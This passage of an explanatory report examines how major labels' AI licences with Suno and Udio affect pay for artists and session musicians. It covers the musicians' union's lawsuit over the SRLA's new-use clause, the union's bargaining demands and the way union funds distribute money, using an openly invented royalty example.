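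That shows Sureel had at least one serious customer before Warner, but not how accurate its software is. In its announcement, Warner gave no test results or error rates and did not say it would use Sureel to divide the money from Suno. Warner's ownership of Sureel could also be a problem. Warner says Sureel will keep operating as a standalone platform for the wider industry, but if Sureel ever divides a pool of money between Warner's recordings and those of other companies, those companies will want some way to check its calculations.

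Sureel's method might in theory pick out a bass part in a recording, but the resulting payment would go to the owner of the master. Good attribution could strengthen a session player's argument for a share, but it wouldn't create a right to one.

### One artist's cheque, with invented figures

All the figures in this example, including the royalty rate, are made up to show how the rules work. They are not estimates of what Suno, Udio or any label pays.

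An AI music service has one million subscribers paying $10 a month, so it takes in $120 million a year. It sets aside 25%, or $30 million, for recordings, and one label's catalogue gets 40% of that, or $12 million. Publishers and songwriters are paid separately. The singer of "Ferry at Six" has a 20% royalty rate and still owes the label $50,000.

Her recordings account for 0.1% of the label's streams. She has also agreed to let fans rework her songs, which account for 0.5% of all uses of the label's catalogue on the service. For simplicity, the label's $12 million is the same under both rules.

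| | Market share | Use of a named song |
|---|---|---|
| Her share of the label's pool | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Amount assigned to her recordings | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Her royalty at 20% | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Her cheque if the label recoups | $0 | $0 |
| Debt remaining | $47,600 | $38,000 |
| Her cheque if the label ignores the debt | $2,400 | $12,000 |

Her royalty would be about five times larger under the named-song rule than under market share. If the label recoups, though, her entire first-year royalty would go toward her debt under either rule, and she would receive none of it. With no other income to reduce the debt, she would clear it in a little over four years under the named-song rule and in almost 21 years under market share.

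Some other artists would earn more under the market-share rule, such as a singer with many streams whose songs nobody wants to remix, or one who refused to take part in remixes but whose label counted her streams anyway. If a contract treated the AI money as licensing income and paid the artist 50%, every royalty in the table would be two and a half times as large. The bassist and the string players get nothing under either rule.

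### How the labels shared their Spotify money

Labels have previously received money that wasn't tied to any particular recording. The majors acquired shares in Spotify around the time they first licensed music to it. When those shares became valuable, artists argued that their recordings had created the value, but ordinary royalty clauses weren't written to cover stock sales. The three majors handled the shares differently.

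Sony and Warner sold Spotify shares in 2018. Sony paid its artists whether or not they had recouped their advances, while Warner paid only those who had, according to Contactmusic. In her negotiations with Universal that year, Taylor Swift obtained a clause giving all of the label's artists part of the proceeds from any sale of its Spotify shares, regardless of what they owed.

Sony therefore paid indebted artists a share of this kind of windfall in 2018, while Warner did not. Universal protected its artists because a star with unusual bargaining power asked it to. This gives Warner's artists reason to ask whether their Suno money will go toward paying down their debts to the label. But Warner's 2018 decision concerned a one-off sale of shares, and the company could choose a more generous policy for AI.

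Universal kept its Spotify shares until 2026. In April it announced that it would sell half of them and that "artists will share in the proceeds", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal is selling 50% of its Spotify stake, generating around $1.4 billion* (2026). On the earnings call, an analyst asked how much "leakage" from the proceeds there would be through tax and payments to artists. Ellis gave no figure and said the payments would be "consistent with our royalty policies".

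The best available estimate is based on figures from Bill Ackman, an investor whose firm was bidding for Universal. He had written to Universal's board that selling the whole stake would raise about $3.1 billion and that artists would get some $866 million, or 28%. Ingham applied the same percentage to half the stake, which was then worth $1.45 billion, and estimated that artists would get roughly $405 million. He thought Universal would probably divide the money by each act's share of the label's Spotify streams over the past 18 years, which would be a market-share rule.

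Shares in an AI company could raise the same issue. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, so a 1% stake would have been worth $54 million. If a label accepted a lower royalty in exchange for shares, it would be moving money from the part of the deal that artists' contracts cover to a part they may not cover. Swift's clause reportedly concerned Spotify.

Artists can wait a long time for money that a label has firmly promised them. Universal raised $467 million from selling Spotify shares in the first half of 2026, and Music Business Worldwide calculated that about $131 million of that would go to artists at Ackman's proportion. Universal had not said when it would pay them, or whether it would pay in stages as it sold its remaining shares.

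## Does the union contract oblige labels to pay session players for AI use?

The AFM's case against Universal and Warner depends mostly on one paragraph of the SRLA, Article 21(a), which sets the price of a new use by reference to other union agreements. No union agreement covers AI, so the labels say they owe session players nothing under the current contract.

### The lawsuit

The AFM sued two parent companies, Universal Music Group, Inc. and Warner Music Group Corp., in federal court in New York on June 5, 2026. Warner Music Group (2026) objected in a July 10 letter to Judge Edgardo Ramos that the Warner parent was a holding company that had not signed the SRLA, owned no copyrights and had no licence with Suno or Udio. On July 24 the union replaced the Warner parent with two Warner labels that had signed the SRLA, Warner Records and Atlantic Recording, but hardly changed its allegations.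 Sony has no deal with Suno or Udio and is not a defendant.

The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) contains one claim, for breach of a labour contract, under a federal statute that lets unions and employers enforce collective agreements in court. The union alleges that the labels broke the SRLA by failing to pay and by failing to give notice. It asks the court to declare that they did and to award damages in an amount to be decided at trial, with interest and legal fees. It has not asked for an order stopping the licences.

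Many of the allegations begin "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something that a party thinks is true but can't yet prove. Warner complained that every important allegation against it was of this kind. That is a fair criticism of the union's claims about payment, since the terms are secret, but not of its claim that licences exist, because Universal and Warner announced them. The union believes that the SRLA covers thousands of the licensed recordings, but listing them is difficult because, according to its complaint, the labels won't identify them.

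The suit concerns only the deals with Suno and Udio. But Universal and Warner have also signed licenses with other AI companies, such as Klay, and if Article 21(a) applies to the Udio deals, it presumably applies to those licenses too.

### How Article 21(a) works

The current SRLA took effect in March 2023 and was due to expire in January 2026, but the parties extended it to July 31, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026). Warner's letter cites an earlier edition, the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2017). Article 21(a) of that edition has the same wording that the union quotes in its complaint. This section takes the rates and other articles from the 2017 edition, so some of the sums may have gone up since.

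The agreement covers instrumentalists, arrangers, orchestrators and copyists, and it counts anyone who makes a computer or synthesizer play on a record as an instrumentalist. Article 26 makes everything they record work made for hire, which the company may exploit in all media, "whether now known or hereafter invented". Article 21(a) deals with what the company owes the players when it puts a recording to a new use:

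1. **Trigger.** The company uses a recording made under any SRLA since January 1954 "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The SRLA covers recordings made for commercial release on disc, as downloads or through streaming.
2. **Payment.** The company pays the musicians what they would have earned if they had originally made the recording for the new purpose. The figure comes from "the AFM agreement that would then be effective" for that purpose, and includes pension contributions but not health contributions.
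3. **Notice.** Before the new use, the company must send the union a form called Exhibit F. It gives the songs, artists and release dates, the intended use, the licensee's name and contact details, and the date of the transfer. The company can send a redacted copy of the licence instead.

Article 21(a) refers to a company that "uses" a recording. That probably covers a company that licenses its recordings for others to use, as Universal and Warner have done. Paragraphs 21(b) to 21(g) set special rates for certain licences and are drafted as exceptions to 21(a), which would be unnecessary if licensing didn't count as use.

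Suppose the label licenses "Ferry at Six" to a film studio for $40,000. The SRLA doesn't cover films, but the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) has a separate motion picture agreement with its own pay scale. The bassist and the four string players should therefore get what they would have earned for recording music for the film. If the scale were a hypothetical $400 each, they would get $2,000 in total, plus pension contributions. The label would tick "Motion Picture" on Exhibit F and fill in the film's title. The AFM's *New Use Agreements* explains the rule with a similar example, an album track used in a commercial.

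A cheaper film licence has a simpler formula. If the studio paid $5,000, the label would owe 7% of the fee, or $350, plus a pension payment. The label would split the $350 between two industry funds for musicians, without having to identify who played on the record.

For AI training the steps go wrong at the second one:

| Question | Reuse in a film | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Does the use fall outside the SRLA? | Yes | Yes, both sides agree |
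| Which AFM agreement covers the new purpose? | The motion picture agreement | None |
| What does each player get? | Film session scale | Disputed |
| What must the label tell the union? | The details in Exhibit F | Disputed |

### What the union has to show now

Universal moved to dismiss the case on August 5, and the two Warner labels did the same on August 14. In deciding these motions, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they support a plausible legal claim. He can dismiss a contract claim if the contract's wording clearly rules it out. If both sides' readings are reasonable, the case normally continues, and both sides can then present evidence of what the negotiators meant.

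The union relies heavily on this test. Its opposition brief of September 4 argued that Article 21(a) is "reasonably susceptible to more than one interpretation" and that the union needs only a plausible reading to survive dismissal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. That is roughly right, but the clause's words have to allow both readings, and a disagreement between the parties isn't enough to make it ambiguous.

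### Does a missing rate mean no payment?

Universal and Warner both argue mainly that Article 21(a) sets no rate of its own and instead uses the rate in whichever AFM agreement covers the new purpose. They say no such agreement exists for AI, so no rate applies. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit over Udio AI* quotes Universal's lawyers as saying that a payment measured by an agreement that doesn't exist "is no payment at all".

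At a hearing on July 21, the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that there was no rate for AI use in the SRLA and "no underlying agreement for AI use". But the union argued in letters to the court that the "new use" clause "applies to all new uses", not only those for which another agreement already has a rate, according to Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026). It called the labels' reading "nonsensical" given how quickly technology changes.

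It also described the clause as a 1999 bargain that let the labels reuse recordings for purposes nobody yet knew about, in exchange for a promise to pay the musicians. If the labels owe nothing whenever a use is too new to have a rate, they keep that freedom without paying for it.

Under the clause, the company "shall pay" if it uses a recording for any purpose the SRLA doesn't cover, which favours the union. The payment step favours the labels, because it refers to "the AFM agreement", which implies that one exists, and has no fallback for when none does. On the labels' reading, the duty to pay disappears for the newest technologies, which are least likely to have an AFM agreement, even though Article 26 gives the labels rights in media that nobody has invented yet. It's hard to believe that musicians would knowingly have accepted both terms, although unions do sometimes accept bad ones.

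The clause would still have a use under the labels' reading. The union could negotiate an agreement for each new medium, and Article 21(a) would then automatically apply that agreement's rates to old recordings. The agreement wouldn't have to be with the labels, since film rates come from a deal with film producers. If an AI company agreed to a union scale for musicians who record training material, the AFM could argue that Universal and Warner had to pay that scale too. But Article 21(a) refers to the agreement in effect at the time of the use, so a scale agreed in 2027 might not apply to licences granted in 2025.

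The SRLA also shows that the parties could exempt new technology. In an October 2011 side letter on music videos, they recognised that methods of showing videos had changed, and agreed that labels could use comparable new methods "without any New Use payment" unless the parties later decided otherwise. No such exemption exists for AI, but this is only modest support for the union, because the 2011 exemption covered just the showing of the same videos for the same purpose.

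Even if the judge decides that the labels owe something, he will still need a figure. American courts sometimes supply a reasonable price when two parties clearly intended payment but left the amount open. They are more reluctant to do so in a collective agreement, because wages are supposed to come from bargaining. Warner cites several decisions to that effect, including a 1976 appeals court ruling that a court may not impose a collective contract's substantive terms. The AFM replies that it isn't asking for new terms and wants the court only "to enforce what the parties wrote". That is a good answer on whether the labels have a duty to pay, but the contract gives no figure for AI. The union's case would be much stronger if it could find one in another part of the contract.

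The union also wants part of the money the labels received for settling their copyright claims, as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit over Suno, Udio* reported. This is harder to fit into Article 21(a), because a label whose recordings Suno copied without permission wasn't using them for a new purpose. The complaint partly answers this by alleging that the settlements licensed the catalogues retroactively. If so, the labels in effect approved the earlier copying and accepted money for it, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the settlements. Warner says no AFM agreement entitles musicians to settlement proceeds.

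### Can the union borrow the sampling rate?

The union's best candidate for an existing rate is in the SRLA's terms on sampling, which define a sample as a portion of a recording encoded into a computer or similar device for playback in another song. The label owes $400 for the first sample of a master used in a new record and $250 for any further samples of the same master. If the label earns more than $25,000 from the licence, the total rises to 2% of its revenue. The money goes to a fund that divides it equally among the musicians it can identify. If a producer sampled the strings and bass of "Ferry at Six", the five players would get $80 each, less the fund's expenses.

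The union argues in its brief that these terms cover part of what Suno and Udio do, so there is a rate for the court to use even under the labels' reading. The comparison works for the encoding, because training does involve copying recordings into a computer. It works badly for most of the rest:

- The sampling terms exclude material that reproduces a recording "in its entirety or substantial entirety", and developers normally train on whole tracks.
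- A sampler plays the copied sound back, whereas a model ordinarily generates new sound.
- The new song must be a commercially released record. Most songs that people make on Suno never become one.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the union's main case. If AI use is a kind of sampling, the SRLA already covers it, and Article 21(a) applies only to purposes that the SRLA does not cover. Parties may plead alternatives, so the inconsistency doesn't defeat the argument, but it makes relying on the sampling terms look more like a backup than the natural reading of the contract.

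The arguments for paying session players fit Starstruck's Remix mode better than they fit AI training. If the original bass line is still audible in a fan's reggae version, the bassist could reasonably say that Udio had sampled it. Article 20 of the SRLA might also apply, since it generally requires a new session payment when a label uses one record in another. It exempts a remix whose content is otherwise identical, but a reggae version with new drums might not qualify. However, Starstruck had not launched when the union filed its brief, and these arguments would produce payments for particular remixes rather than for training.

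The union also suggests looking at how the output is used. An AI-generated song may end up on a streaming service or in a video, and the AFM has agreements with rates for both. But no union musician played on the generated song. Article 21(a) requires payment to the people who made the recording that the company uses, so the union would have to show that streaming a Suno song also uses the recordings in the training set. It would then have to identify those recordings, and nobody can reliably trace an ordinary output back to particular ones.

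The suggestion is even weaker against Universal, which has licensed only Udio. Udio no longer allows downloads, although the complaint, citing the labels' earlier complaint, alleges that it lets users put songs on Spotify. Suno does allow them, so if the union can make this argument at all, it will be against the two Warner labels.

### How the parties dealt with video games and foreign licences

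Labels and the union have argued about new uses before. Each time, they ended up with percentages in place of full session pay. In the 2017 edition, the special rates include these:

| Licence | What the label owes |
|---|---|
| Video game, flat fee under $30,000 | 3% of the fee |
| Video game, flat fee of $30,000 or more | $198 per musician, plus extras and pension |
| Sound chip in a consumer product, or a programme made for new media | 3% of revenue |
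| Film or television made and shown only abroad | 3% of revenue, from $100 to $3,500, plus pension |
| Commercial made and shown only abroad | 4% of revenue, from $150 to $3,500, plus pension |

Both sides use this history to support their positions. At the July hearing, Warner's counsel said that the video game and foreign provisions came out of "a dissimilar dispute" about whether an applicable AFM agreement already existed for those licences, and that the parties resolved it "at the bargaining table". The labels want to resolve the AI dispute the same way. The union takes the history to show that the parties treated the reach of their existing terms as an open question until they agreed on specific rates, and that nobody assumed a label owed nothing just because no rate had been set.

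Warner's distinction is valid, because in the earlier dispute the union could at least argue that an existing agreement applied, and it has conceded that none does for AI. The outcome of that dispute also supports the labels' view that the industry normally sets prices for new uses by bargaining.

But two letters attached to the SRLA give the union some support. In October 2011 the AFM gave up its claims to past new-use payments for video games, consumer products and new media, "under Article 21 of the SRLA or on any other basis". In April 2017 it gave up a wider set of claims, including those for foreign licences. The labels evidently thought the claims were worth settling. But parties often settle doubtful claims, so the letters don't prove that the labels owed anything. They would be much stronger evidence if the union could show that it had been claiming payment for something that no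 AFM agreement covered, perhaps a sound chip in a greeting card or a toy. The union could present such evidence if the judge finds the clause ambiguous.

The amount owed also depends heavily on the choice of rate. In the previous section's invented example, a label earned $12 million a year from an AI service. At 3%, it would owe $360,000. If a court instead applied the $400 sampling fee once to each of 100,000 recordings, the label would owe $40 million, more than three times its yearly income from the licence. Session pay for every player on every track could cost even more. Article 21(a) works well enough for one song in one film, but it can give absurd results for a licence that covers a whole catalogue. Some kind of percentage is therefore the sensible answer, though a judge could also treat the problem as a reason to leave the figure to the parties.

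### The case for notice

The union can win its claim about notice even if it loses its claim about payment. It says the labels had to tell it which recordings they licensed, to whom and for what purpose, whether or not they owed any money. According to the complaint, the labels have given the union none of this information.

Warner replies that Exhibit F is required only "in order to effect such a 'new use'", which it takes to mean a new use for which some AFM agreement supplies a rate. On that reading, a label doesn't have to file the form if there is no rate. But the wording doesn't say that. "Such a 'new use'" most naturally refers back to the trigger, the use of a recording for a purpose that the SRLA doesn't cover, and both sides agree that AI is such a purpose. Warner's reading would also let each label decide, without telling anyone, that no agreement applied, leaving the union without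 the information it would need to disagree. The AFM similarly complains in its brief that a company could escape liability by failing to file the notice.

Exhibit F lists a few common uses and has a box marked "Other", with four blank lines for describing the medium and the project. The box suggests that the parties expected to report uses they hadn't thought of. It isn't conclusive, because a label might also need "Other" for a use that has a union rate, such as television, which has no box of its own.

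Warner's remaining argument is that the union's reading would be absurd because labels would have to report every licence, "covered or not". But the SRLA already has a similar rule. Under Article 24(b), a label must notify the union and two musicians' funds within 60 days of "each sale, assignment, lease, license or other transfer" of a recording made under the agreement. The notice must specify the recording, the intended use, the date and the licensee. This duty applies whether or not a new-use payment is due. Some older recordings are exempt if the label licenses them only for use in other records, and an inadvertent failure isn't a breach if the label promptly corrects it after a reminder.

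This makes notice the strongest part of the union's case, assuming the 2023 contract left Article 24 unchanged. However, the amended complaint doesn't cite Article 24 and bases the notice claim entirely on Article 21 and Exhibit F. Exhibit F's heading refers to both articles, so the judge may well consider them together. If he rejected the claim as written, the union could ask permission to add Article 24.

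Winning on notice alone wouldn't get any musician paid, and the damages could be small. But the union would probably get a list of titles, or a redacted copy of each licence. It could compare the list with its session records to work out how many of its members had played on licensed recordings. The union doesn't have that number now, and having it would be very useful in negotiating a rate.

### Standing and the bargaining table

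Warner has two further objections to the union's right to bring the case. One is that the AFM lacks standing, meaning that it hasn't suffered a concrete injury that a federal court can remedy. Warner says the musicians have no contractual right to AI money and have therefore lost nothing. This assumes that Warner is right about the contract, which is the question in dispute. If the union is right about the SRLA, its members have gone without pay that they earned, which is a common kind of concrete injury.

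Warner also pointed out that the complaint doesn't name any musician the labels owe a particular sum, and said that it describes only hypothetical future revenue. That argument was more persuasive in July than it is now, because Suno says it began sharing revenue with its partners when it launched v6 in September.

The labels also object that the union is using the court to improve its position in talks on the next SRLA, in which AI is a central issue. Warner called the suit an attempt "to place a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". Universal's spokesperson complained more mildly that the AFM "chose this route during our collective bargaining negotiations".

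The suit surely gives the union leverage, which may be part of why it sued. But a party can enforce an existing contract while negotiating the next one, and the SRLA gives the AFM few other ways to resolve a dispute. The agreement provides for a meeting every October to discuss disputes but has no arbitration procedure, as Warner acknowledged in a footnote. The union told the judge that it was therefore "compelled to come to court".

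Warner argues more persuasively that the union wouldn't be bargaining for AI pay if it already had a right to it. But people often negotiate to clarify a right or to set the amount owed under it, and the union is also asking for things that Article 21(a) plainly doesn't provide, such as consent. The union also has reason not to rely on bargaining alone, because when the parties agreed new rates in 2011 and 2017, it gave up its claims for the years before. A pending lawsuit makes it harder for the labels to get the same concession for little in return on the licences they signed in 2025.

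### The July hearing and the wait for a ruling

On July 21, Judge Ramos put the moral case for payment to the labels, asking why they shouldn't pay the music's authors when they were presumably benefiting from licensing it to AI companies. Article 26 of the contract doesn't help the musicians, because it makes the company the author. Warner had already reminded the court that the players own no copyright in the recordings and can claim only what the contract gives them.

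His other questions were more encouraging for the labels. He compared AI to sampling in rap music, another new use that unions, artists and labels eventually handled through negotiation. "Why is this any different?" he asked. The union now cites the sampling terms as a source of rates, but the two sides had to bargain for those terms.

The judge then said he understood Universal to be arguing that the contract required it to sit down with the union or the artists and work out how they would benefit, not that the musicians "are not entitled to anything". Orin Snyder, Universal's lead counsel, said that was "precisely correct".

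Snyder's position was softer than the one Universal took in its motion two weeks later, when it said it owed no payment. It is also hard to find support for Snyder's position in the contract, because Article 21(a) doesn't mention negotiation. If the labels must negotiate over a new use, the union could fairly ask why Universal licensed Udio before telling the union which recordings were involved. Snyder may only have meant that Universal was willing to bargain, as it was already doing.

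Judge Ramos encouraged both sides to keep talking and paused discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents. Written arguments on the motions were due to finish on September 11, and no ruling had been reported by late October. He could dismiss the claim for payment and keep the one for notice.

If either claim survives, the union can ask to see the Suno and Udio licences. Warner told the court that this would expose "sensitive AI licensing negotiations and terms", so the labels would have a strong reason to settle before handing over the licences. If both claims fail, session players will be paid for AI use only if the union wins payment in the next contract, and they will get nothing for the 2025 licences unless the labels agree that the contract will cover those licences.

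## What is the union asking for in the next contract?

The AFM had been negotiating the next SRLA for almost five months when it sued. It bargains with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records together, so any AI terms they agree on will also apply to Sony, which the lawsuit doesn't cover.

The American Federation of Musicians named two priorities: protection from AI, and better wages, health cover and pensions. It may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. The first sessions took place in Los Angeles on January 13–15, 2026, and a second round began in New York on March 10, according to the union's *AFM Rally for AI Protections & Fair Pay* (2026). Sessions in August didn't produce a deal either. The last known extension of the old contract ran out on July 31, but US labour law generally requires employers to keep existing pay and conditions while they bargain,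 so session players should still be getting union scale.

On October 20 the union launched a public campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid". Its website, the American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), gave November 3 as the date for resuming talks. By early December no agreement had been reported.

### What a session pays now

A player earns $488.29 for a standard three-hour session, which may yield up to 15 minutes of finished music, according to the American Federation of Musicians' guide for employers. One player must act as leader and receive double pay. The bassist and four string players on "Ferry at Six" would cost the label $2,929.74 in wages, plus $412.80 for their pension fund and $150 for health cover.

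Some existing rules require a label to pay when technology lets it hire fewer people. A violinist who overdubs four parts earns four players' wages. If a label supplies an instrumental track for an artist's tour, the musicians on the track who aren't on stage get $170 plus pension for each show, or a lump sum. The union could present payment for AI training as an extension of the same idea. But a label can't count the sessions lost to AI-generated strings the way it can count overdubs and concerts.

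### Consent, credit and compensation

The campaign has three demands, one of which is consent. *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) describes consent as a right to approve or refuse the use of a recorded performance for training or for building a clone. *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026), written for the union's New York local, describes it as a right to "opt in or out", which could mean two very different rules. If a player doesn't answer, an opt-in rule keeps the recording out of the training set, while an opt-out rule lets it in.

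For old recordings, that choice matters more than almost anything else in the demand. Many of the players have died or moved, and an orchestral session could involve 40 people. If every player had to opt in, one who couldn't be found could keep a track out of a licence. The labels are very unlikely to accept that, but they might accept an opt-out for old recordings, or a rule letting the union consent on behalf of everyone who played.

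Consent would be much easier to get for new recordings, because the label could ask each player at the session and record the answers on the B-4, the form it already uses to report who played and what they earned. The contract would also have to stop labels from hiring only the people who said yes. Refusing consent would do little about existing models, since Suno can't simply remove a bassist's playing from v6. A refusal would take effect when the company next trained a model from scratch.

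The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) asks whether recording owners can bargain away individual performers' interests. Between labels and session players, Article 26 of the SRLA already largely settles that question in the labels' favour. On consent, the union wants to regain some of the control its members gave up.

Credit would cost the labels less. Houghton describes it as complete attribution whenever a union performer's recording goes into a training set. A label would have to match its licensed tracks to its session reports and publish the names, without the addresses and social security numbers that the B-4 also contains. This would credit people for contributing to the model, not to a particular song it generated.

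The SRLA's standard paperwork already includes something close to the list of tracks. When a label passes its duty to pay musicians on to a licensee, the licensee signs an "assumption agreement" with an attached schedule listing every song with its recording date, length and identifying code. If the licensee doesn't pay, the union can seek damages or a court order against it. If Suno or Udio had to sign such a form, the union would have a direct claim against the AI company and a record of what the label had licensed.

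Houghton says compensation means a direct share of revenue, licensing fees and residuals. The campaign materials don't specify a percentage. Houghton also suggests that each major label could earn "billions of dollars" from AI companies, including some outside music. That looks very optimistic for these deals, since Suno's total subscription income was running at a little over $300 million a year in February.

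### The labels' position and the union's leverage

Universal and Warner have told the court that AI pay belongs in these talks, which commits them to discussing it but not to any amount. They haven't publicly offered anything on consent or credit for session players. Houghton also reports the argument that the older contracts weren't written with generative AI in mind. That argument helps the labels in the lawsuit, but in the contract talks it is a reason to write new terms, which the union also wants.

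Elsila thinks the union has leverage because AI companies need huge collections of recordings, and musicians could collectively withhold theirs. The companies do need recordings on that scale, so losing everyone on a major label's catalogue would matter a great deal to a model, even though losing one player would hardly affect it. But the labels own the recordings, so musicians can withhold only new work unless they first win the right to consent to the use of existing recordings.

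Houghton compares the campaign to those of the Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors, singers and broadcasters, against the film studios. Both unions also went on strike for months in 2023, while the AFM has so far held a rally and started a petition. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *AI's Unique Threat to Musicians* argues that musicians have been unable to resist AI copying because their collective organising has been undermined, partly by a 1984 labour board ruling. That claim is too sweeping for session players, who have an industry-wide contract and are trying to enforce it, but their union was certainly more powerful in the 1940s.

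### The recording ban of 1942–44

On August 1, 1942, James Petrillo, the AFM's president, ordered members to stop making records. Radio stations and jukeboxes were replacing live bands with recordings, so musicians who made a record could be helping to put others out of work. The labels released stockpiled recordings and had singers, who weren't in the AFM, perform with vocal groups in place of orchestras. Decca settled in the autumn of 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor settled in November 1944.

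The labels agreed to pay a union fund a small royalty on each record sold, and the fund hired musicians to play free public concerts. In 1947, Congress outlawed payments to funds run solely by a union, and AFM musicians stopped recording again for most of 1948. The union ended that strike by agreeing to a new fund, now called the Music Performance Trust Fund, run by an independent trustee. The money still went mainly to live musicians, and many studio players resented that income from their recordings went to others. The Special Payments Fund, created in 1964, pays recording musicians.

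The trust fund dealt with a problem much like the one AI now presents, in which a machine built on some musicians' work was reducing employment for many others, including people who had never made a record. The tactic would be harder to repeat because Warner could keep licensing the old recordings that Suno wants even while a strike stopped new sessions. Producers can also program parts that needed an orchestra in 1942, or hire players outside the union.

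The union's contract has also been slow to catch up with new technology. During negotiations for the 2017 SRLA, the union was still fighting to tie residuals and pension funding to streaming, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *New Recording Agreement* (2017). By then, the CDs and downloads that the older funding depended on were already declining.

### How the Special Payments Fund divides its money

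Record companies that have signed the SRLA pay into the Special Payments Fund twice a year. According to *Main Annual Distribution*, the fund's explanation of its rules, these payments are based on the companies' revenue from audio streams worldwide, with some limits, and from sales of recordings made in the United States or Canada, or elsewhere with AFM players. The fund subtracts its expenses and pays the rest to musicians every August.

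It doesn't need to know which songs earned the money, because it divides the pool by wages:

1. It takes each musician's union-scale recording wages for the previous five calendar years.
2. It counts the latest year in full, the year before at 80%, and the earlier ones at 60%, 40% and 20%.
3. It divides the musician's weighted total by the weighted total for all musicians, and multiplies the result by the money available.

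In the fund's example, a musician earned $1,000 in each of the five years, for a weighted total of $3,000. All musicians together earned $10 million a year, for a weighted total of $30 million. The musician therefore gets one ten-thousandth of the $8 million being distributed, or $800.

If the pool and total wages stayed the same every year, the bassist's one session on "Ferry at Six" would bring in about $130 the first year and $391 over five years. After that it would bring in nothing, even if the label were still earning money from the song. The bassist would get the same amount if the song had flopped. These payments are a fair way to supplement working musicians' income, but they aren't royalties on their recordings.

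For music videos, the fund instead divides the money for each song equally among the eligible people who played on it, as it does with sampling fees.

In 2013 the Special Payments Fund also distributed $7,785,000 that several major record companies had paid to settle claims from audits, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *The Sound Recording Special Payments Fund Announces a Special Distribution*. The settlement divided the sum equally across the years 2002 to 2011, and the money went to musicians who had been eligible in those years. Labels could spread a payment for past AI copying in a similar way. But the 2013 money settled claims that the labels had underpaid the fund itself, so it isn't a precedent for giving musicians part of what a label recovers from someone else.

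### Could the funds handle AI money?

The existing system for collecting payments would carry over fairly easily to AI licences, since the labels already report revenue to the funds, submit to audits and pay percentages. The closest thing in the SRLA to a Suno licence is a rule, in place since 2023, for licences covering a whole catalogue on services such as TikTok. Under that rule, labels contribute at the same percentages as for streaming.

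The AFM could also win compensation at a rate that makes almost no difference to anyone's income. SAG-AFTRA has a similar TikTok rule for singers, with a rate of 0.36% of a label's worldwide receipts, subject to a cap linked to US receipts, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved* (2024). On the hypothetical $12 million licence used earlier, 0.36% is $43,200. If Suno paid its entire $300 million in subscription revenue to labels, which it doesn't, the same rate would yield $1.08 million for all the singers combined.

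Distribution is harder, because the recordings used for training may be decades old:

| Method | Who gets paid | Problem for AI licences |
|---|---|---|
| Recent wages | Players with union recording wages in the past five years | Leaves out retired players on the licensed recordings |
| Equal shares for each song | Eligible players on that song | Needs complete session records and a price for each song |
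| Free concerts | Musicians hired to perform | May pay nobody whose work the label licensed |

Equal shares for each song come closest to what the campaign promises, but old session records are incomplete. The AFM and SAG-AFTRA run a separate fund that pays session performers royalties from digital radio and from abroad. For one distribution, its staff had to work out who had played on more than 9,000 recordings, because foreign societies and music services never identify the session players, according to AFM Local 655's *Membership Benefits* (2025). SAG-AFTRA reported that in 2020 the fund was paying more than 42,000 performers an average of about $1,500 but lacked the information to pay some others.

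That experience suggests this is expensive but possible. A workable AI fund could pay musicians for each recording whose players are known, hold some money back for late claims, and eventually divide the rest according to recent wages or put it into pensions. Someone would still have to decide how much each recording earned. Paying an equal amount per track would be crude but wouldn't depend on attribution software.

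Even a generous SRLA fund would leave out many musicians, because the contract covers only recordings made under its terms. In *We Need a Union*, Ray petitions the AFM to bargain for independent musicians too. A federal statute on royalties for private copying, published on govinfo, gives session musicians, "whether or not members" of the AFM, 2⅝% of the money set aside for sound recordings, or 1.75% of the total. Congress created that share, though, and the union can't obtain it for non-members through a contract with four companies.

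### What SAG-AFTRA won for singers

SAG-AFTRA already has AI terms with the same major companies. Its members approved them in April 2024, as part of a contract that expires on December 31, 2026. The terms cover what labels release but don't mention training.

Under the main rule in SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, a label needs a singer's consent before it releases a recording featuring a digital replica of that singer's voice. The consent must be in a separate document that describes the intended use. It normally covers one project, and an album counts as one project. Session singers get at least the union rate for three songs, while featured artists get whatever their contracts provide. If a singer disputes the consent and the label promptly makes a good-faith effort to withdraw the track, the singer can take no further action. Otherwise the case goes to arbitration, with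 damages limited to the label's net revenue from the track.

These terms would rarely apply to an ordinary song made on Suno. The label isn't releasing the song, and the agreement defines a replica as a voice created exclusively from one singer's recordings and readily identifiable as that singer. A model trained on thousands of voices doesn't fit that definition. Even a synthetic voice made by blending the voices of ABBA's four members wouldn't count. A backing singer whose recordings Warner supplied for training v6 therefore has no right under this agreement to refuse that use or be paid for it.

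Under a second rule, a label that releases a track with wholly synthetic vocals in place of singers it would otherwise have hired must pay the usual streaming contributions to the singers' fund, as though a human had sung. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) bulletin states that labels will also negotiate pay if they license such a track for another medium, but the agreement provides only for bargaining over "appropriate consideration, if any". The whole rule applies only to recordings protected by US copyright, so it would not cover a track with too little human authorship to qualify.

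The AFM could benefit from copying the idea of having labels pay into a fund when they release synthetic strings instead of hiring players. The consent rule would help its members much less because it depends on the performer being recognisable. Fans can recognise a singer's voice, but very few could identify the violist on "Ferry at Six", so the rule would protect almost no session players. Session players need a rule that applies when the label hands over the recording, and the AFM would be the first of the two unions to get one from these labels.

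## Can featured artists refuse to have their music used?

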